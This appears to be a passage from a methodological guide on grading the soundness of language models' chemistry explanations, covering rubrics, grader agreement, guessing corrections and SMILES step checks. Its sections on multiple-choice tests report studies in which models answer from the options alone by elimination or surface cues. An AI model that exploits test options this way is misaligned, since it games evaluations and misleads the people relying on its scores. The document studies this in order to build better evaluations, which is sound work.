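| Response | Where the hydroxide's oxygen ends up | Effect of fluorine on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acetate | Faster |
| B | Ethanol | Faster |
| C | Acetate | Slower |
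| D | Acetic acid | Faster |

### Two more pairs of questions

Hydrogen bromide (HBr) adds to the double bond of propene, CH₃–CH=CH₂, putting a hydrogen on one carbon and a bromine on the other. Normally the hydrogen goes to the end carbon, which already has more hydrogens, and the product is 2-bromopropane. With an organic peroxide present, the bromine mostly goes to the end carbon instead, and the main product is 1-bromopropane.

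LibreTexts' *Hydrogen Bromide and Alkenes* attributes the change to a chain reaction of radicals, which are atoms or molecules with an unpaired electron. The peroxide splits into radicals, which take hydrogen atoms from HBr and leave bromine atoms. A bromine atom bonds to the end carbon of propene because that puts the unpaired electron on the middle carbon, where it is more stable. This radical takes a hydrogen atom from another HBr molecule, releasing a bromine atom that continues the chain.

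A model can answer "1-bromopropane" without any of this if it has memorised that peroxide reverses the addition. The follow-up is to ask for the main product with hydrogen chloride (HCl) and peroxide. The memorised rule gives 1-chloropropane, but the main product is still 2-chloropropane. The bond in HCl is so strong that the carbon radical needs energy to pull the hydrogen away, which makes the chain reaction slower than the ordinary addition.

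Some models will have memorised this exception too, since many textbooks state that the peroxide effect works only with HBr. Asking why hydrogen iodide (HI) also fails then helps, because the reason is different from that for HCl. With HI, the difficult step is the first one in the chain, in which iodine bonds to carbon. That bond is so weak that forming it doesn't release enough energy. A response that cites a strong hydrogen–iodine bond has wrongly applied the explanation for HCl to HI.

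Ethene, CH₂=CH₂, is useful for measuring how often a model explains a correct answer badly. Its two carbons are identical, so HBr gives bromoethane with or without peroxide, although the mechanisms differ. Nearly every model should get the product right, and an expert can then check whether the explanation uses the radical chain when peroxide is present. Because the product is the same either way, ethene would be a poor choice for a question about products alone.

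The other pair of questions concerns nitration, which replaces a hydrogen on a benzene ring with a nitro group, NO₂. If the ring already has a chlorine, the nitro group can attach next to it (the ortho position), opposite it (para) or in between (meta). LibreTexts' *Substituent Effects in Electrophilic Substitutions* lists the proportions for chlorobenzene as 35% ortho, 64% para and 1% meta.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that chlorobenzene reacts at the ortho and para positions, and explains that chlorine donates electrons to the ring, making it more reactive there. The follow-up question is whether chlorobenzene reacts faster or slower than benzene. The explanation implies that it reacts faster, since the ring is the nucleophile and extra electrons would make it more reactive. But Reactivity in Chemistry's *Activation and Deactivation* lists its rate as 0.033 times that of benzene,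 or about 30 times slower.

Chlorine has two opposing effects. It pulls electrons out of the ring through the single bond that joins them, and it donates some back from its lone pairs. The pull is stronger, so the whole ring becomes less reactive. The weaker donation helps only at the ortho and para positions, so those still react faster than meta. The model's explanation includes a real effect but gets the overall change in reactivity backwards.

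The error is easy to make because the rule behind it usually works. Most groups that direct the nitro group to ortho and para also speed up the reaction. Phenol, which has an OH group in place of the chlorine, gives equal amounts of ortho and para product and reacts a thousand times faster than benzene. Halogens such as chlorine are the exception.

The same procedure works for other reactions. The question writer states the wrong explanation in full, then applies it to related cases until it predicts a result that an experiment has shown to be false. For the pupil who cancels the 6s in 16/64, the fraction 12/24 exposes the mistake, because cancelling the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

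### Lucky answers in multiple-choice tests

Many benchmarks offer a choice of answers, because a program can then mark them. This adds another way to be right without a sound explanation. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and that it either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If K is the share of questions it knows, then:

K + (1 − K)/4 = 0.70, so K = 0.60

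If a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right without guessing and guesses the other 40, 10 of the guesses are correct. Its score is then 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers is luck. This share rises sharply as the score falls. At 40% accuracy, the model gets only 20% of the questions right without guessing, and half of its correct answers are luck. With ten options instead of four, only about one in 21 correct answers would be luck at a score of 70%.

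Assuming that the model guesses evenly among the four options can overstate how much it knows. If it could rule out two of them whenever it didn't know the answer, its guesses would be right half the time. It would then know only 40% of the answers, and three in seven of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

Models get information from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the questions, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. One hidden question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because it was the only item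 not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

Not all of this success came from such tricks. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 reasoning traces by strategy and found that models often recalled relevant facts or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When models tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, their version matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong. A model that works out the question and then answers it is using real knowledge. But a correct choice doesn't show whether the model used chemistry or noticed which item was the odd one out.

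*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the largest study of the problem. The researchers tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Random guessing explains only part of this gap. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly without options should get 62.5% with four options, by guessing a quarter of the rest correctly. If it gets 70%, the options have added 7.5 points beyond guessing. After Raman and colleagues made a similar correction for guessing, nearly every model still did better with the options.

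The gap could also arise when a model works out an answer, finds that it isn't listed and picks the nearest option. Raman and colleagues saw this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Strict marking could explain some of the remaining gap, because a program graded the free answers and might have rejected correct ones in an unexpected form. The models tested are also old. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, got 77% without options, which left less room for options to help. The gap may differ in current models, but an evaluator can measure it by running the same questions with and without options.

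Harder wrong options did not reliably stop models from answering without the question. MMLU-Pro is a version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU with more difficult questions and ten options instead of four. Most models gained less from its options than from MMLU's, but they still beat chance without seeing the questions, and two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

The ICML version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model chose was often misleading about its actual mistake. This suggests caution in using wrong options for diagnosis, for example by making one option match B's mechanism and another match C's.

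Another approach removes the correct option and keeps the others. *None of the Others* (2025) presents this as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them.

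All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points, and the weakest, Llama 3.3, fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, so a drop suggests that the model relies on familiar patterns.

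But the altered question is also a different task. In one example, where the original answer was "Reassurance", a model could correctly conclude that the patient needs only reassurance, but then choose the most harmless treatment listed instead of "none". Models may also be biased toward or against "none". When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, and their traces suggested that they suspected a trick. With the questions visible, one DeepSeek model more often made the opposite error, choosing "none" in only 58% of the cases where it was correct. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a model depends on seeing the right answer, but not that its medical reasoning was wrong.

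### What each change costs

Removing the options prevents a model from answering by elimination, but many questions don't work without them. "Which of the following is a nucleophile?" has no single answer without its list. Raman and colleagues filtered out questions that depended on their options, keeping about 63% of one collection of benchmarks and 7,130 of 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Their filter was crude and probably discarded some usable questions, but the others it discarded would have needed rewriting by hand.

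Free answers are also harder to mark. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, wrote 816 chemistry questions with short answers because models can often solve multiple-choice ones by elimination. But a molecule can have several valid names (ethyl acetate is also ethyl ethanoate), so they accepted any name that a program could convert into the right structure. The problem is worse when the answer is a whole mechanism. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* grades 319 mechanism problems by exact match, and acknowledges that this may give too little credit to plausible alternative pathways.

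An easier compromise is to let the model reason first and show it the options afterwards. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores obtained this way were a good guide to performance without options. The method works best for models that can then answer without further reasoning, because a model that reasons again after seeing the options can still exploit them.

Replacing the correct option with "none" keeps the marking automatic, but an expert has to check every question. In the medical study, that check eliminated 32 of the 100 questions. The remaining options must be clearly wrong, which is hard to ensure when some are nearly right. If the ethyl acetate question included "acetic acid and ethoxide" as an option, a model might choose it over "none" because it is close to the true answer. A correct "none" also doesn't show which answer the model would have given, and a random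 guess is still right a quarter of the time.

Removing the options or leaving the correct answer off the list would not distinguish A from B. Both responses give acetate and ethanol in the first case and lead to "none" in the second. Only a question about the mechanism or one of its consequences can distinguish them.

Follow-up questions take the most expert time. Someone has to work out what each likely wrong mechanism predicts and find experimental evidence for the correct answer. Each follow-up also adds another response to grade. Many follow-ups have only two plausible answers, such as "faster" or "slower", so a guess will often be right. In the earlier example, 10 of the 70 correct answers were lucky. If the model also guesses on a two-way follow-up to each of those 10, it will get about five right. If it gets the follow-up right whenever it knew the original answer, about 65 correct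 answers remain, and one in 13 of them is still luck. A second, independent follow-up reduces that to one in 25.

The evaluator should save the model's original explanation before asking about oxygen-18, because the question reveals that it matters which bond breaks, and the model may then correct an explanation it would otherwise have left as B. The evaluator should grade the original explanation and the follow-up answer separately. If a model writes B and then correctly places the label in acetate, it has contradicted itself, and its first explanation is still unsound.

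## Grading explanations with an expert rubric

A rubric divides the decision about whether a saved explanation is sound into smaller ones that another person can check. Without a rubric, two experts may look for different things, and a bare verdict leaves no record of what was wrong.

### From a mechanism to six items

The expert first writes the reference mechanism, the approved account that graders compare with each response. For ethyl acetate and hydroxide, the reference matches response A. The expert should record the evidence for each step, such as the oxygen-18 experiments that show which bond breaks, so that a grader who doubts the reference can check it.

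The rubric should next list the alternatives that graders should accept. For this question, they include the route in which water attacks the carbon, and a last step in which hydroxide, not ethoxide, takes the proton from acetic acid. Each rubric should cover one question rather than ester hydrolysis in general, because an explanation that is wrong for ethyl acetate could be right about the bond in another ester. In water, for example, tert-butyl acetate breaks at the same bond as in response B.

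The expert then splits the mechanism into items that a response passes or fails, and marks the essential ones. The table shows these items for the ethyl acetate question, with grades for the four responses from the previous section. Response B says that hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon, and C says that the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide. D is true but stops before the last proton transfer. The acyl–oxygen bond joins the carbonyl carbon to the single-bonded oxygen.

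| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hydroxide is the nucleophile | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2. It attacks the carbonyl carbon (essential) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3. A tetrahedral intermediate forms | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4. The acyl–oxygen bond breaks and ethoxide leaves (essential) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5. A final proton transfer gives acetate | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
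| 6. No false claim about how the reaction proceeds | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Explanation** | Sound | Unsound | Unsound | Sound |

B and C give the right products, but each fails at least one essential item, so their explanations are unsound. D gives the wrong products, but its explanation is sound in what it covers.

To pick out the essential items, the expert should correct each error and check whether the rest of the explanation still supports the answer. The expert should also mark any claim that a chemist would rely on to predict a related case, such as which reactant donates the electrons or which bond breaks. The first check alone would let C through despite its impossible first step, because swapping the two roles in that step turns C into A.

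A small change in an item's wording can lead a grader to accept an error. If item 2 read "a bond forms between hydroxide and the carbonyl carbon", C would pass it, because that bond does form in C. The item has to state the direction of the attack. But a grader should accept what a response clearly implies. "Ethoxide leaves" is enough for item 4, because ethoxide keeps its oxygen, so the bond between that oxygen and the carbonyl carbon must have broken.

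A response can fail an item by leaving something out or by saying something false, but only a false statement also fails item 6. D omits the last proton transfer, so it fails item 5 but passes item 6. A response that said only "hydroxide hydrolyses the ester" would also pass item 6, but it would fail both essential items because it doesn't explain how the products form.

Item 6 catches errors that nobody expected, including invented steps added to an otherwise correct mechanism. Suppose a response gives A's mechanism but adds that hydroxide is a catalyst that the reaction regenerates. This is false, because the reaction uses hydroxide up. The response fails item 6, but its explanation is still sound because the question is about products and the claim is a side remark. If the question had asked how much hydroxide to add, the same claim would be essential. Graders should copy out any claim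 that fails item 6 so that the expert can decide whether it matters. If it does, the expert should add an essential item and have everyone regrade.

Work on training models with rubrics uses similar rules. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 items for each question and label them essential, important, optional or pitfall. A pitfall item covers a common or serious mistake, much as item 6 does. The researchers also wanted each item to be checkable by itself, without specialist knowledge. Items 1 to 5 nearly meet this standard because each states the fact the grader has to find, but item 6 can't, because only someone who knows the chemistry will recognise an unexpected false claim.

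Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same list of general items, such as "response contains correct information", for every question. Models trained with this list did worse than models trained with question-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the general items not covering what a particular question requires or the common mistakes in answering it.

### Piloting, blinding and grading twice

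Before the real grading starts, the graders should try the rubric on a small set of responses. The set should include A to D, because their correct grades are known. It should also include a very short sound explanation and one in which water attacks the carbon, since both are easy to fail by mistake. If a grader passes C on item 2, the item probably needs rewording. If the rubric changes after the real grading has begun, the graders will have to regrade the earlier responses.

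Graders should not know which model wrote a response, because they may read a famous model's mistakes charitably. Even with the name removed, layout and recurring phrases can reveal the model, so the evaluator should also put every response into the same plain format and shuffle the responses.

Hiding whether the final answer is correct also helps. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, asked a doctor, a nurse and a medical student to compare explanations by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could read images, with explanations written by experts. The graders knew neither who had written an explanation nor whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. Such blinding is never complete, since a chemist who reads "acetate and ethanol" will know it is right. The evaluator can remove the final answer and mix in some responses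 like D, so that graders can't assume every explanation leads to a correct answer.

Two graders should then grade every item independently. When they disagree, they should find out why before anyone settles the grade. If one of them misread the response, rereading it may be enough. If they read the item differently, its wording needs to change. If they disagree about the chemistry, they need to consult the literature or a third expert, and the evaluator should drop the question if the evidence doesn't settle it. The evaluator should also keep the original grades, because agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the rubric is reliable.

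### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of grades on which two graders agree, but this can be high by chance if nearly every response passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each fail 10 of 100 explanations on item 2, and 5 of those explanations are failed by both. The graders agree on 90 explanations, the 5 that both fail and the 85 that both pass. If each had picked 10 explanations to fail at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had failed 50 explanations, with 45 in common, they would also have agreed on 90, but kappa would be 0.80.

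Kappa can be low simply because errors are rare, as they may well be among a strong model's correct answers. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ChemExplain*, when eight chemists rated the quality of questions about chemical explanations. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so Chen and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to such clustering. The chemists' average AC2 was 0.913.

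Gwet's measure can make agreement look too strong to someone estimating how often explanations are unsound. In the example where each grader failed 10 explanations, its version for pass-or-fail grades is 0.88, twice the value of kappa. Yet both graders failed only 5 of the 15 explanations that at least one of them failed. The estimate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how the disagreements are settled. The evaluator should report these counts for each essential item along with any single figure.

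### Nine physicians and GPT-4V

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied much of this procedure to GPT-4V. The model is long out of date, so its error rates are only of historical interest, but parts of the design are still worth copying.

The researchers took 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a medical picture quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Separating these three parts made it easier to see where an explanation had gone wrong.

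A medical student sorted the questions into nine specialties, and the researchers recruited one physician for each. The physicians first answered the questions, both with and without outside resources. They then graded GPT-4V's responses with access to the journal's official answers and explanations. They marked each of the three parts correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explained any faults they found.

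GPT-4V answered 169 of the questions (81.6%) correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% without outside resources and 95.2% with them; the first score was not significantly different from GPT-4V's. But the physicians found flaws in the explanations for 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%). The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. These add up to more than 35.5% because some explanations had flaws in more than one part.

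The 35.5% is the share of explanations that were flawed, and the share that were unsound is probably lower. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis and cited several pieces of evidence, but did not realise that two skin lesions shown at different angles came from the same disease. Correcting this would leave the diagnosis well supported. A more serious flaw appeared in a question about pupils that respond to near objects but not properly to light. GPT-4V gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, which shows the same sign but has a very different cause, so its explanation did not support the correct answer over that alternative.

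The three grades do not separate these cases well. "Partially correct" could mean a missed detail, a small inaccuracy or a gap in the logic. For the reasoning part, the guidelines defined "incorrect" as severely flawed reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion. A physician who followed this definition literally could not give that grade to severely flawed reasoning behind a correct diagnosis, which is what the study was meant to find. Pass-or-fail items, some of them essential, would have avoided both problems.

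Most questions had only one grader. To check agreement, Jin and colleagues had the 34 internal medicine cases graded a second time. Kappa was 0.470 for the image description, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning, which they describe as moderate to substantial agreement. These figures are rough because they come from so few cases, all in one specialty. Still, the graders agreed least about the image descriptions, where the main study found most of the flaws. This may be partly because the guidelines were the same for every question. Physicians had to check for "key visual elements", and each had to decide what was key. Question-specific items would have named those elements in advance.

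Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find flaws in a larger share of GPT-4V's correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.917, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of physicians were identical. This suggests that weaker graders missed errors and that the true rate of flaws was higher than 35.5%, but it is not proof, because there were only nine physicians and each graded different questions. Differences in question difficulty seem unlikely to explain the pattern, because easier questions would have raised a physician's score and left the model less room for error, which should have produced the opposite correlation.

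Without outside resources, the physicians who graded the explanations had answered 46 questions incorrectly, and GPT-4V got 36 of those right. So for more than a fifth of GPT-4V's correct answers, the grader was judging the reasoning behind a diagnosis he or she had missed. Having the official explanation gave these graders something to check against, but it may also have led some of them to mark down a valid argument because it differed from the official one, or to read the official reasoning into a vague response.

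Yang and colleagues' study shows why experts should look for specific errors instead of giving an overall preference. Among 95 cases that GPT-4V answered correctly, graders rated its explanation and the expert's equally good in 61, preferred the expert's in 19 and preferred GPT-4V's in 15. Yang and colleagues concluded that when GPT-4V answered correctly, its explanations were nearly as good as the experts'. But they looked for factual, visual and reasoning errors only in the 55 wrong answers. Graders can rate two explanations equally good without checking either for false steps, so the study could not measure how often a correct answer had an unsound explanation.

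### Rubrics in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks use much more specific criteria than the GPT-4V study. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 life science research tasks with 19,020 expert-written criteria, or about 25 per task. Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review and needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among reviewers in the field.

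The criteria cover usefulness as well as truth. A response with the right conclusion can lose credit for overlooking an important limitation of an experiment, or for giving too much or too little detail. A response passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the credit. That threshold is reasonable for judging whether a scientist could use the response, but a sound explanation can still fail, and one with a false essential claim can pass. An evaluator interested in soundness should label the criteria about truth and report the results on them separately.

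*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses different methods to grade different parts of a chemistry answer. Software checks structures, equations and numbers, so that two ways of writing the same molecule get the same grade. A language model grades mechanistic explanations point by point, and people review uncertain verdicts. Each point counts independently, so unless the rubric makes some points essential, a response could name the wrong bond and still get most of the credit.

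OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (November 2026) introduced MedChemBench, which also grades explanations separately. It has 99 questions based on published papers and patents in medicinal chemistry, the design and improvement of compounds for use as drugs. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), a Japanese news report, a typical question describes a research project up to a certain point, including the target, the compounds tried so far and some of the results. The grading criteria draw on what the researchers found later, which the model doesn't see.

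The four main parts of MedChemBench's grading are scientific explanations (35.78% of the credit), molecular structures (37.49%), ranking and selecting compounds (17.51%), and predicting numerical values (8.92%). An explanation must be based on the evidence in the question. 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) gives the example of explaining why one compound is a better choice than several others.

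Checking an explanation against the evidence in the question is a good way to catch invented evidence, but which other errors it catches depends on what evidence the question includes. If the ethyl acetate question gave only the products, B's mechanism would fit them. If it also gave the result of the oxygen-18 experiment, B's mechanism would contradict that result, and a grader could see the error without knowing the textbook mechanism.

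GPT-6 Astra earned 91.05% of the credit for explanations but only 50.42% for ranking and selection, so it was evidently much better at explaining evidence than at choosing compounds. But these averages can't show how often a correct choice came with a bad explanation (the unsound-when-correct rate), because they don't link the two grades for the same response.

### Faulty references and unlisted routes

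A rubric can produce wrong grades if its reference explanation is wrong. If an expert had mistakenly used B's mechanism for ethyl acetate, graders following the rubric perfectly would have failed A and passed B. This is a risk with difficult questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, estimated that published literature contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The experts who reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later estimated the error rate at 18%.

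The reference explanation can be wrong even when the reference answer is right. Weiqi Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) prepared HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, and list mismatched rationales among the original's faults. An evaluator who checks only the answer key would miss these rationales, and one who uses a rubric based on them would fail sound explanations.

One way to check a reference answer is to have experts answer the question before they see it. Chen and colleagues did this for 600 of their questions, each of which asks which feature of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. At least five of the eight chemists chose the official answer for 94.0% of the questions. The other 36 lacked that majority, even though a model had already screened them for quality. The official answer may still be right for some of these, since it came from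 a published paper that the chemists had not yet seen, but these are the questions to recheck first. If almost every strong model fails an essential rubric item, that item may also be wrong, though the models may instead share a misconception.

Valid explanations that nobody listed are harder to prepare for. A grader who has only the item "hydroxide is the nucleophile" will fail a response in which water attacks the carbon, although there is good evidence for that route. Graders need a way to flag a response that fails an item but may be correct. The expert then looks for evidence and, if it supports the route, adds the route to the accepted alternatives and regrades earlier responses that used it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's paper on MedChemBench acknowledges a similar risk, that a workable drug design may lose marks because it differs from the published one, and calls for comparing the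 grades with those of independent medicinal chemists.

### Finding the graders' own mistakes

Experts can also miss errors because a response reads well. C uses the right vocabulary, names the right intermediate and reaches the right products. A tired grader may read the correct direction of attack into it and not notice that it states the opposite, especially if they know the final answer is correct. Grading the explanation item by item helps, particularly if graders have to quote the words that justify each pass on an essential item. For C, they would have to copy out "the carbonyl carbon attacks", which makes the reversal hard to miss.

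The evaluator can measure how often graders pass unsound explanations by planting some responses with known errors among the real ones. The planted responses should match the real ones in length and confident tone. Suppose the graders pass 2 of 20 planted responses, so they miss about 10% of unsound explanations. If they mark 18% of the real explanations as unsound, and they never fail a sound one, the true rate is about 20% (0.18 divided by 0.9). Twenty planted responses give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, and that estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The evaluator should also plant some unusual but sound explanations to measure how often graders fail those.

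Graders should answer the questions themselves first, as the physicians in the GPT-4V study did. A chemist who gives B's mechanism for ethyl acetate probably should not grade responses to that question, even with a rubric. This check matters most for item 6, where the rubric can't specify what to look for.

### Keeping the cost down

Expert grading is slow and expensive, which is why Jin and colleagues used one physician for most of their questions. If five models each answer 100 questions and a grader takes three minutes per response, grading every response twice takes 50 hours, not counting the time to write the rubrics and settle disagreements. OpenAI tested 11 models on MedChemBench at various settings, with 10 attempts per question, and collected 60,390 responses. At three minutes each, one expert would need about 3,000 hours to grade them once. Evaluators working at that scale have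 to leave at least some of the grading to software or a model judge.

Smaller studies have easier ways to reduce the grading work. To estimate the unsound-when-correct rate, experts only need to grade responses with correct answers, plus enough others to keep the grading blind. They can grade the essential rubric items first and leave the rest for responses where more detail would be useful. If a second grader can't grade every response, the evaluator should choose a random sample from all the topics, because agreement on 34 internal medicine cases is little evidence of how well two dermatologists would agree.

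## Checking each step of a mechanism by rule

Software can do part of the experts' work if a model writes down which molecules are present after each step. A program can check thousands of these mechanisms in minutes, applying the same rule to each. Such step-level checks test each intermediate step of a response instead of only its final answer. However, they catch only errors that change the notation, so they miss some unsound explanations.

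### Molecules as text

The usual notation is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), which describes a molecule in a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, and neighbouring atoms share a single bond unless a symbol marks another kind, such as "=" for a double bond. Parentheses hold side branches, and square brackets hold atoms that carry a charge. The notation leaves out most hydrogens because software can work them out from the number of bonds each atom normally forms.

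Ethyl acetate is `CC(=O)OCC`. From left to right, this is a carbon, the carbonyl carbon with its double-bonded oxygen in parentheses, the single-bonded oxygen, and the two carbons of the ethyl group. Response A, the sound account of how hydroxide splits ethyl acetate, looks like this:

| Stage | Molecules present |
|---|---|
| Start | `CC(=O)OCC` (ethyl acetate) and `[OH-]` (hydroxide) |
| After hydroxide attacks the carbonyl carbon | `CC([O-])(O)OCC` (tetrahedral intermediate) |
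| After ethoxide leaves | `CC(=O)O` (acetic acid) and `CC[O-]` (ethoxide) |
| After the proton transfer | `CC(=O)[O-]` (acetate) and `CCO` (ethanol) |

A molecule can have many SMILES strings, because the writer can start from any atom. For example, `CCOC(C)=O` is also ethyl acetate. *MOLECULARIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) varies the spelling of the molecules in its questions, since a model that understands a structure should not depend on how it is written. To compare two strings, a program such as the open-source chemistry toolkit RDKit converts both to a canonical form, one fixed spelling for each molecule.

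### Running the checks on three responses

The simplest check is whether each string describes a possible molecule. Suppose a model adds hydroxide to the carbonyl carbon without opening the double bond. The resulting string, `CC(=O)(O)OCC`, gives that carbon five bonds. Carbon forms at most four, so RDKit rejects the string.

A program can also check that each step conserves atoms and charge. Every row of the table above contains four carbons, nine hydrogens and three oxygens, with a total charge of −1. A row with a different total would mean that the mechanism had created or destroyed atoms or charge. This check works only if the model lists every molecule and ion, including by-products such as ethoxide.

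Neither check needs a reference mechanism. With a reference, the program can also compare the molecules after each step with those an expert approved. The table below shows the results of all these checks for A and for the two unsound responses with the right products, B and C. In B, hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon and displaces acetate in one step, and in C, the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide.

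| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every structure is valid | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Each step conserves atoms and charge | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The products match the key | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The intermediates match the reference | Pass | Fail | Pass |

B fails only the comparison with the reference, because it has no tetrahedral intermediate. Its structures and totals contain no errors, and the same mechanism operates under other conditions. A misassigned mechanism will usually pass any check that doesn't use a reference for the particular reaction.

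C passes every check. It lists the same molecules as A in the same order and differs only in which atom supplies the electrons for the new bond. SMILES records the bonds and charges before and after a step, but not how the electrons moved in between.

The comparison can catch an inverted explanation if the inversion changes a structure. In one case from *oMeBench*, a model starts from a nitrogen compound and reaches the right alkene, a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond. The reference mechanism goes through a carbocation, which has a positively charged carbon, but the model's intermediate has a negatively charged carbon. An expert noted that this reverses the polarity of the reaction. A program can detect the reversal without analyzing the polarity because the SMILES string includes the charge.

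### Step checks in ChemCoTBench-V2

In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark ChemCoTBench-V2 around such checks. Its 5,620 questions cover understanding molecules, editing them, improving their properties and predicting reactions. The model must fill in a template with a fixed series of steps. For each step it gives a short rationale and a structured output, such as a SMILES string, a count or the name of a reaction type.

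The benchmark scores each response in three layers. Layer 1 is the final answer. Layer 2 is whether the model followed the template, regardless of the chemistry. Layer 3 tests the chemistry in the structured outputs, and for most tasks it has two kinds of check:

- Rule checks, which the paper calls Type-I, need no reference. They test, for example, whether a SMILES string is valid, whether a ring count is right or whether a step conserves atoms.
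- Reference checks, or Type-II, compare the outputs with an approved set of steps for the same question.

To pass either kind of check, a response must pass every check of that kind. Tasks that ask for an improved molecule have no reference checks, because many different molecules could be good answers.

In one example, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the correct product of a reaction but named a reaction type that differed from the reference. Answer-only grading would have given it full marks, while Layer 3 recorded the step where it went wrong. But the programs test only the structured outputs, so they would not check C's claim that carbon attacks hydroxide if it appeared in the rationale.

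GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the reference steps by filling in the same templates after receiving the correct answers. Guo and colleagues kept a set of steps only if it passed the automatic checks, and they inspected or discarded conflicting sets by hand. They had already fixed the templates, so giving the models the answers couldn't influence which steps the benchmark tests.

To validate this procedure, three chemists independently judged the steps in 300 traces as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. The program agreed with the resulting labels on 87.4% of steps (kappa 0.74), nearly as often as the chemists agreed with one another (90.1%, kappa 0.79).

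Agreement on whole responses is bound to be lower, because a single failed check fails the response. If disagreements were spread at random, the program and the experts would agree on every step of a five-step trace about 51% of the time (0.874 to the fifth power). Two experts would do so about 59% of the time. But the disagreements clustered in tasks with several acceptable routes, such as working backwards from a product to its starting materials, so the program should agree with the experts less often than this on those tasks and more often on the others.

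### What a failed check means

In the SMILES equivalence task, the model has to decide whether two strings describe the same molecule. The eight models tested gave the right answer 86.9% of the time on average, but only 29.9% of their responses passed all the reference checks.

These two figures set a minimum for how often a correct answer came with a failed check. Even if every response that passed the checks had the right answer, those responses would account for only 29.9 of the 86.9 points. The other 57.0 points, about 66% of the correct answers, must come from responses that failed at least one check. If every failed check meant an unsound explanation, the unsound-when-correct rate would be at least that high.

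Lucky guesses could account for about 13 of the 57 points. The question has only two possible answers, so a model that knew the answer in 73.8% of cases and guessed in the rest would also score 86.9%.

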